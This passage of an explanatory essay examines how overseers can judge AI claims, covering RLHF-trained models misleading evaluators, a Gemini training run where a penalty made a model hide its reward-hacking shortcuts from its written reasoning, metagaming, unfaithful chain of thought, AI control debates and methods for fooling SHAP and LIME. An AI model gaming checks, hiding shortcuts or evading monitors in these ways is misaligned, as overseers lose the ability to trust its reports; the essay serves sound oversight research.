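An AI result in October 2026 provided an unusually clear test of the coherence check. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether any setting of a group of switches satisfies every rule on a list. Each rule lists three switches with a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its listed position. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each additional switch doubles the number. Many practical problems, such as chip design and scheduling, can be expressed in this form.

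Computer scientists had found methods faster than trying every setting, but their worst-case running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) is that there is some constant c greater than 0 such that every method of solving 3-SAT with n switches needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. Under a stronger version, SETH, no method can stay substantially faster than trying every setting as the rules name more and more switches.

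Researchers used both ETH and SETH as assumptions without being certain of either. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow put SETH among the assumptions that nobody could be completely confident in but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), Ryan Williams estimated a 70% chance that ETH was true and a 25% chance that SETH was.

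On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that ETH is false, and SETH with it. According to Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the model found a method that, apart from a smaller factor, needs at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps for some constant C. As n grows, log log n divided by √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, however small.

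An overseer who had checked this claim against the literature would have found many papers that assumed ETH. But most of them prove that if ETH is true, some other problem is hard, and those results remain correct if ETH is false. They are evidence that researchers found ETH useful. The main evidence for ETH itself was that many capable people had looked for a much faster method and failed. An overseer who counted the papers would have treated one repeated assumption as many independent reasons to reject the claim.

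Practical experience could not have helped either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new method with the best bound just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, far more than any computer could store. Programs that solve such puzzles would behave the same whether ETH was true or false. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) expects that no version of the new method will ever beat the standard method in practice.

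A computer-checkable proof in Lean settled the matter. Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic released its own refutation, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler, human-readable proofs. OpenAI had asked Williams to lead the outside effort to understand and check the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed ETH. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and that the team produced a clearer one before the release.

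Experts who had relied on ETH for decades gave it up within days, whereas Snow and Semmelweis had much less success persuading their colleagues. The difference was probably due more to the kind of evidence than to the experts' open-mindedness. Experts could check the proof line by line, so they didn't have to find the refutation plausible to accept it. If an AI system made an equally surprising claim about a drug without a proof, an overseer could judge it by little except its plausibility.

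Strong expectations can also stop people from looking for evidence against them. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using tools that mathematicians already had. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University says that people's belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress. Luo and colleagues worry that neuroscientists might similarly drop a study because a model predicts a different result. That would sometimes save effort, but if the model is repeating an error in the literature, they could miss a breakthrough.

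This makes coherence checks weakest on the discoveries people most want from AI. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 fit what experts believe and 100 conflict with it. Of the 900, 800 are true; of the 100, only 10 are. A judge who rejects all 100 conflicting claims raises the share of accepted claims that are true from 81% to 89%, and rejects only 10 of the 810 true claims (about 1.2%). An overseer who measured the judge on a typical sample would probably be satisfied, even though the judge had rejected every true claim that would have shown the experts to be wrong.

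## What happens when a system's answers are shaped to seem plausible?

A plausibility check provides evidence only if false claims fail it more often than true ones. The opening example assumed that 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones pass. Suppose the hospital's AI system then changes so that 90% of its false claims pass too. The likelihood ratio for a pass was 3 and is now 1, so a pass no longer changes the overseer's belief. A failure is equally uninformative, because 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones now fail.

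| False claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one pass, starting from 50% | Belief after five independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 45% | 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 88% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 55% | 71% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The change is most dangerous when nobody notices it. After a claim passes five checks, an overseer who still assumes that true claims pass three times as often as false ones will be 99.6% sure of it, even though it has only an even chance of being true. More checks make the mistake bigger if the same change affects all of them.

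The ratio can even fall below 1. In the experiment with GPT-5's maths solutions, the small model that scored them one at a time tended to give higher scores to the false ones, so a high score was evidence that a solution was false.

*Tailoring* means shaping outputs to pass a check. This can happen because someone selects the outputs that pass, because training rewards the system for passing, or because the system works out for itself what will pass. Only the last involves anything like an intention to mislead, but passing the check can stop being evidence for a claim even without such an intention.

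### Picking an answer that passes

Suppose an AI system generates several candidate answers to a question, and the overseer sees only one that has passed the check. If each false candidate has a 30% chance of passing and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of k false candidates passes is

1 − 0.7ᵏ

With ten candidates this is 97%. The table compares questions on which every candidate is false with questions on which every candidate is true.

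| Candidates tried | Chance of a pass if all are false | Chance of a pass if all are true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 83% | nearly 100% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 97% | nearly 100% | 1.03 |

Selection does less harm when the system produces both true and false candidates for the same question. If half of them are true, an answer picked at random from those that pass is still true 75% of the time. So selection can improve a system's answers to questions that it can partly handle. But the overseer loses the warning about questions that the system can't handle at all. Without selection, 70% of those questions would lead to a failed check, but with ten candidates to select from, only 3% do.

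The chance is lower than 97% if all the false candidates share a flaw that the check detects, because trying more of them then won't help much. Two independent checks also make selection harder, since a false candidate has only a 9% chance of passing both. The chance that at least one of ten candidates passes both is 61%, but it rises to 99% with fifty candidates, which a language model can write very quickly.

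Answers can be shaped to seem plausible without anyone intending harm. A doctor might ask a model to try again until its answer looks right, or a developer might release whichever version of a model its testers like best. For the drug pair, the system might analyse the patient records in ten ways and show the overseer the analysis with the neatest gradient. The overseer would need to know about the other nine analyses but couldn't discover them from the answer itself.

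Picking the most impressive candidate creates a further problem, described by *Goodhart's law*. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

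In a simple model, an answer's score is its quality plus its superficial appeal, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 each. The best-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average, with half of that coming from quality. If appeal varies three times as much as quality, the best-scoring answer will be 7.9 points above average, but quality will contribute only 0.8 of them. The overseer still gets a slightly better answer than average, though it looks far better than it is. Selection makes answers worse only if quality and appeal conflict, as they might if people score an honest "I don't know" below a confident guess.

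### What training on approval does

Many developers adjust chat models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training may reward whatever made those answers persuasive.

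*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own tests. In both tasks, the evaluators didn't know which outputs came from before RLHF and which came from after.

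| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Highest possible likelihood ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Reading, with a reward model based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

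The last column overstates the ratios because it assumes that evaluators accepted every correct output, when they rejected some. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three setups, while correctness barely improved. In the first setup, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the outputs after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each setup made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The students also put in slightly more effort, spending longer on the programs from the trained model and writing more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

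Training also changed the model's wrong answers. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when it was wrong. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which made the error easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their reasoning errors were subtler, so there were fewer contradictions to reveal the errors.

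### Was this ordinary training?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the experiment was realistic. They examined its code and found that the training software had cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their average length. When they used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The trained model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, could not recognise one. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

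They then reran one of the two reading setups with complete passages, a newer model and a prompt that let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, which shows that this kind of training can improve accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know how convincing the remaining errors were.

When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model and prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had in the original setup. Missing information alone therefore can't explain the original result, although the critique's summary attributes it entirely to that. The older model or its prompt must have mattered too. The criticism is also weaker for the programming task, where the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat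 surprised if the flaws they found there accounted for most of the effect.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the effect as unintended.

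The critics seem right that the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training on questions that raters can check. But the flawed setup may be more relevant to an overseer of opaque claims, because a reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as a hospital that cannot see how its AI system reached a warning. Together, the two studies suggest that training on approval teaches models to be accurate when raters can tell right from wrong, and to be persuasive when they can't. This conclusion is tentative, since both studies used small models and Chandna and colleagues reran only one setup. But Chandna and colleagues don't question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

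### A penalty that hid the warning signs

Training can also remove a sign that overseers rely on without changing the behaviour behind it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google, as part of its safety work on that model, analysed a training run that had gone wrong in this way. Google meant to penalise a model for earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

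Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew in line with the signs, to 126. The number it didn't mention would have grown from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start, while the problem appeared to have shrunk by more than half.

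In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But it was one small run, and Google did not use it for any product, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar result with openly available models. The researchers added a standard penalty, normally used to keep a model close to its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A developer can therefore make reasoning less informative without specifically punishing honest statements in it.

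*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this finding is depends on whether the testers measured what the models did or what they wrote, because the two moved in opposite directions in Google's run.

### When the system works out what will pass

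Selection and training can shape a system's answers to seem plausible even if the system represents nothing about its overseer. A more capable system might also reason about how people will assess it. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", and found that a model did more of it as training went on, in safety tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI says metagaming causes no harm by itself, but that a model would need it to get around monitoring. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a related change, in which a model in training increasingly favoured hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions.

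None of this shows a system trying to make an overseer believe a particular false claim, but developers have reason to expect systems to move somewhat in that direction. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses incentives and argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning.

Intent would matter to an overseer mainly because it can make separate checks fail together. If someone selects an answer for its consistency, a dose-response test that wasn't used in the selection can keep its full value. But a system that anticipates both checks could tailor its answer to pass both, and passing the second would then add little or no evidence. Of the assumptions behind the table of five independent passes, intent most threatens independence.

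Checking a system for deceptive intent can miss answers that have been shaped to seem plausible. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs by probing the activations of a model that RLHF had made more misleading. Their probe did little better than chance, although in earlier research a similar probe had identified the bad outputs of a model deliberately trained to misbehave, with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.993. A system can therefore appear free of deceptive intent while people accept most of its wrong answers.

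### Plausible research that doesn't work

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the blogger and alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) builds a much larger argument on the same point. AI control is research on preventing disasters even if an AI system is deliberately trying to defeat its safeguards. Wentworth thinks deliberate deception by early advanced systems is a fairly small part of the danger, and that more of it comes from "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.

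Wentworth describes a scenario in which a company asks an AI system how to keep much more powerful future systems safe. The system produces a proposal that looks good. Nobody can safely test it, because the test would require building the dangerous system. The company's researchers believe they have solved the problem, so they go ahead. Asking the system to criticise its own proposal may not help. Wentworth claims that an argument that sounds good to those particular researchers is much easier to find than a real solution, so a search will usually find such an argument first.

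This is the selection problem with very few true candidates. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would work, and the researchers accept 90% of the proposals that would work and 5% of the others. Their judgement has a likelihood ratio of 18, far better than any judge's in the previous section. Even so, fewer than 2% of the proposals they accept would work.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, replied that Wentworth had described the approach's limits reasonably. But he thought stopping deliberate sabotage was so clearly useful that it deserved a substantial share of safety research, perhaps 20% or more. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their point of disagreement, which was how likely deliberate scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, but that neither had really argued it. They therefore disagreed about priorities, and Shlegeris did not deny that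 plausible but wrong research is a risk.

In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, a reader points out that people would also test these systems on problems with checkable answers, so a system that had solved old puzzles in physics or biology might have earned some trust. The reply is that this success may not carry over to problems where nobody can check the answer, because evaluators have predictable biases there and training will favour outputs that appeal to those biases.

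Events since then fit this response fairly well. AI systems have proved famous theorems that software could check, while hardly any model in *TASTE* was clearly better than chance at judging safety proposals. But a model that judges proposals poorly could still write good ones.

One commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions* doubts that slop is a separate problem, arguing that an AI system that produces slop is simply weak, and that more capable systems will help people make fewer mistakes if they have the right aims. The post treats Wentworth's argument as plausible and infers that capabilities research and safety research may share more goals than people assume.

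The objection assumes that greater capability always makes answers more accurate, but in the experiments on reading, its effect depended on what the reward could detect. Wentworth's scenario concerns a problem on which even experts can't detect much, so making the system more capable could improve its arguments faster than its solutions. Nobody has observed the whole scenario, though. The evidence for its first step, that people accept convincing errors, is much stronger than the evidence that a company would stake everything on an untested proposal.

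### Two scientists who gave people what they expected

Scientific fraud shows what can happen when someone deliberately shapes results to pass plausibility checks. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of breakthroughs between 1998 and 2002. In 2001 he published about one paper every eight days.

Several of his false claims showed patterns that made them seem plausible. For example, he and his colleagues reported that crystals of C₆₀, a ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms, conducted electricity without resistance at up to 52 kelvin. They then reported that moving the molecules further apart raised the limit to 117 kelvin. The results therefore had a gradient, and they agreed with what physicists already knew about the effect of wider spacing in related materials.

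Other laboratories failed to repeat Schön's experiments, but this did not expose him because the devices were very hard to make and the other teams could have lacked his skill. In 2002, physicists including Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise. An investigating committee asked for his original data and found that he had deleted nearly all of it, had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had no working devices left. It found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it considered. The warning signs it listed included data more precise than a real experiment could have produced.

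Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, invented data for studies of everyday behaviour. In a 2011 paper, he and a co-author reported that white travellers at Utrecht station sat further from a black person when a cleaners' strike had left the station dirty. In 2013 he told *The New York Times Magazine* that he had always made sure an experiment was reasonable and followed from earlier research, so he had already done the coherence check that a reviewer might do.

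In 2011, three young researchers who suspected the social psychologist Diederik Stapel's data reported him to the head of his department. He had often claimed to have collected the data himself, and had given colleagues finished files. Three Dutch committees later established fraud in 55 publications. Their final report, *Flawed Science* (2012), noted that his data had nearly always supported his hypotheses and that the effects were improbably large, yet reviewers had seldom objected.

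People discovered both frauds because they noticed details unrelated to the conclusions, such as the noise in a graph, or were close enough to the work to ask for the data, not because the conclusions were implausible. Schön's fraud lasted about four years and Stapel's at least seven. Schön's may have ended sooner partly because more laboratories wanted to build on his devices, though two cases can't establish that.

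Stapel's record also suggests that too many passes can be a warning sign. If true claims pass a check 90% of the time, 50 independent true claims have only about a 0.5% chance of all passing. An overseer whose AI system has passed 50 times out of 50 should suspect that something has selected answers that pass, or that the check is easier than it seemed.

Schön and Stapel are a biased sample to use as precedents for AI, because both were caught. A forger who varied the noise and included some failed studies might still have a good reputation. Schön and Stapel also had to invent their results one at a time, whereas an AI system can produce candidates in bulk.

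### Which checks are cheapest to satisfy?

Nobody has compared how much effort it takes to get a false claim past each of the four checks. The following order, from least effort to most, is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Check | What is enough if the system supplies the evidence | What it takes if the overseer gathers the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A credible story | A laboratory result that could have gone the other way |
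| Consistency | The same error every time | The same error in separately collected data |
| Coherence | A claim that readers already expect | Much the same, since the claim only has to fit what people believe |
| Dose-response | A set of rising numbers | A gradient in real outcomes |

Mechanism comes first because, as the experiments on explanation showed, a credible story costs almost nothing.

Consistency is nearly as easy to produce as plausibility when all the answers come from one system, because a system that has learned an error will repeat it without tailoring its answers to match. Wen and colleagues also found that training on approval made wrong arguments more consistent. Agreement across many related questions is probably harder to produce, judging by GPT-5's false solutions.

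Coherence with established knowledge is harder to satisfy because a system can't change what is already in the textbooks. But this check limits which false claims can pass more than how many. It makes surprising falsehoods harder to get through, but conventional ones can pass easily, as the claim that hormone therapy protects the heart did for years. Tailoring answers to this check would therefore tend to produce errors that fit accepted views, which experts are least likely to question.

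Dose-response ranks last only if the overseer controls the data. If the system supplies the numbers, it ranks second, because a reported gradient is about as easy to make up as a story, as Schön's temperatures show. A gradient in real patients is much harder to produce on purpose, although a confounder can cause one. The Columbia team's electrocardiograms came from ordinary hospital care, so an AI system that flagged the drug pair afterwards could not have altered them, but it could have chosen which of many analyses to show.

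## Do explanations protect overseers better?

If an AI system ran ten analyses of the drug pair and showed the hospital only the neatest one, an accurate explanation of how it reached its warning would reveal the other nine, which plausibility checks can't do. But the overseer would have to tell an accurate explanation from a merely convincing one.

### A rule that doctors could read

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on patient records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but nobody could read what it had learned. Another system learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

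Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the lower death rate recorded for patients with asthma was real. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers rejected the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

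The doctors were doing a coherence check, but on the reason behind the predictions. A prediction of survival for one patient with asthma would have looked unremarkable and would usually have been right. Further tests on records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the model's accuracy. From the rule, the doctors could see that the model reached right answers for a bad reason, and where it would fail once hospitals acted on its predictions.

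An overseer of the neural network could have found the problem by adding asthma to a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. Checking every item this way takes only 50 tests if the record has 50 yes-or-no items. But those items form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and an X-ray has far more features than such a record. An explanation can show the overseer which test to run.

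Caruana and colleagues then built a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones they compared it with. Doctors could see how each factor changed the predicted risk and correct the model where it was wrong. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, favour such models where they are available but note that they are hard to build for images and text.

### Is a good track record enough?

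*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) divides the debate into two camps. On the "Validation View", doctors may rely on an opaque system once it has passed the kind of tests that drugs must pass. On the "Explanation View", they also need to know why it produced a particular output.

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for validation in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and no one is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. But a persuasive theory led surgeons to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, London concludes that putting explanations ahead of accuracy can harm patients whose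 diseases then go undiagnosed. Tempest-Walters's AI epidemiology also does without explanations.

Aspirin is an imperfect comparison for AI. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data (quoted in Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022, *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). A trial of aspirin also tests the same treatment that later patients will take, whereas a test of an AI system covers a sample of its answers, and the next claim may be of a different kind. London's argument is therefore strongest for a system that answers the same sort of question thousands of times, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and weakest for a single surprising discovery.

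Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also defend reliability, but they require more than a high test score. On their account, as Buijsman describes it, experts must have reason to think that a system's output is a sound basis for the decision. A program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail this requirement even if it did well on a test, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. This position is more careful than relying on accuracy alone, but it brings back a coherence check and its weaknesses.

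Reliability also means little if users don't know what a system is predicting. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 definitions of the condition. Most of the models were said to use the same standard definition, but many left out urine output, the best predictor of patient outcomes in that definition. Pierce and colleagues think accuracy is usually enough to justify treating today's patient if the terms are clear, and that scientific explanations are mainly valuable for improving care for later patients.

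Holm argues for explanations with the example of an AI system that recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor may have good grounds for believing the system but can't tell her why it recommended this operation over the alternatives, so she can't properly weigh the recommendation against what matters to her. This is a good reason to want an explanation, but it concerns her right to make an informed choice more than whether the recommendation is correct.

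### Must scientists know how their tools classify?

Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher of science, argues that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their work. If a researcher uses an opaque system to sort a large dataset, nobody can say why it classified each case as it did, so nobody can vouch for those choices. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can cite features on the scan, her training and her past accuracy, but irrelevant features may have influenced her without her knowing. If trust required scientists to give a complete account of their thinking, nobody could trust any of them.

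Peters seems right that complete transparency is too much to ask. But that doesn't show that the explanations available for AI systems are good enough, and Peters accepts that current methods may still need much improvement. He also thinks that reliability isn't enough, and that developers should also test whether the features named in an explanation really affect the output, for example by hiding those features and checking whether the system does worse.

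### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which they suggest may be the worst case, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

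As with Robbins's example of the German translation, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish that it's faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although none of those words had influenced the system.

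Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they can check whether deleting the words an explanation lists as important changes the answer, as it should if the explanation is faithful, while deleting other words leaves it the same. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any simplified account leaves something out. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

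### Fooling SHAP

One of the most widely used explanation methods, SHAP, divides a prediction among the features that went into it. It relies on a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost or gain, which Babic and colleagues illustrate with a taxi ride. Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs $20. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Each person's share is the average of what he or she adds:

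Alice: (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50

Bob: (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50

For the drug pair, the "passengers" would be items in the patient's record, such as age, past illnesses and the two drugs. The "fare" would be the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average. An overseer might learn that lansoprazole added four percentage points to the prediction and a stay in intensive care added ten.

Common versions of SHAP estimate what a prediction would be without a certain item by replacing that item with values from other records. This can produce combinations that no real patient would have, such as a six-year-old with 30 years of heart disease. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building systems that decided by race when they received a real person's record, but used a harmless feature instead when they detected an artificial one. Because the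 explanations came largely from artificial records, they often gave the harmless feature as the main reason and hid the role of race.

The same trick worked on LIME, another popular method, which also tests a system on altered records and then fits a simple model to its outputs. This casts doubt on Peters's suggestion that developers can be more confident when LIME, SHAP and other methods highlight similar features. If the methods share a weakness, their agreement may be uninformative. Peters acknowledges that no single method is foolproof, and his other tests could help. For example, an overseer could change only the race in real records, as long as the altered records still looked like those of real people.

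### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This *chain of thought* can omit what determined the answer, even though it looks like a much richer explanation than a list of features. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that show this. In one, researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for their answers without mentioning the pattern. On one set of tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

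In another case, the prompt included a trigonometry problem and a suggested answer of 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation that arrived at 4. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would give 4. An overseer who read only the calculation would have taken it for independent support for the answer.

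Across a larger set of such tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate in the same research at under 20%. These models are now old, and critics say tests with hints can exaggerate the problem, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems. More importantly, readers could not see the omissions in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

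The same paper mentions a more encouraging finding, that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A model may reach an easy answer first and justify it afterwards, but in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results so it can use them later. So an overseer may be able to trust written reasoning more on hard problems, unless training has taught the model to leave things out, as Google's accidental penalty did.

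Researchers themselves don't always take this precaution. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% relied on that reasoning as an account of how a model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. These estimates are rough because the classifier saw only excerpts, and a paper that relied on such reasoning isn't necessarily wrong.

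### Can tools that read a model's internals do better?

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by examining a model's activations instead of its own account of its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools for doing this help someone predict what a model will do. An explanation that identifies the real cause of a behaviour should let a reader predict what happens when that cause is removed.

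They first built a system in which one AI model finds odd behaviour in another and runs experiments to explain it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a code function that took two numbers named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returned values from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, typically answering 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

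Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it whether the change would alter the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also use one of three interpretability tools: one that answers questions about activations, one that describes them in ordinary language, and one that breaks them down into features. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions on either of the two open models tested.

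The tools sometimes revealed useful information, but they misled the predictor about as often. They usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that had a real effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which criticises this kind of tool, points out that evaluators score its descriptions by how well the activations can be reconstructed from them. A description could score well even if it omits what the activations cause.

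Interpretability tools may still help overseers. In earlier tests, all three helped to uncover a behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide. They may be better suited to finding things that a transcript doesn't show than to predicting the effect of an edit. But in this study, changing the input and running the model again was far more informative than reading its activations, and a whole investigation cost only $1 to $2. An overseer who can run the system should probably try that first.

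### What people do with the explanations they get

Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to want explanations. An accurate system improves decisions only if people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In one study he describes, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an 86% accurate system. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate assistant than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

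These studies show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation methods, such as lists of important features, have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He infers that the methods failed to make the systems understandable, since people who used them were also no better at predicting the systems' outputs. He could be right, but then the case for explanations rests largely on better ones that don't yet exist. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check have had better results in a few studies.

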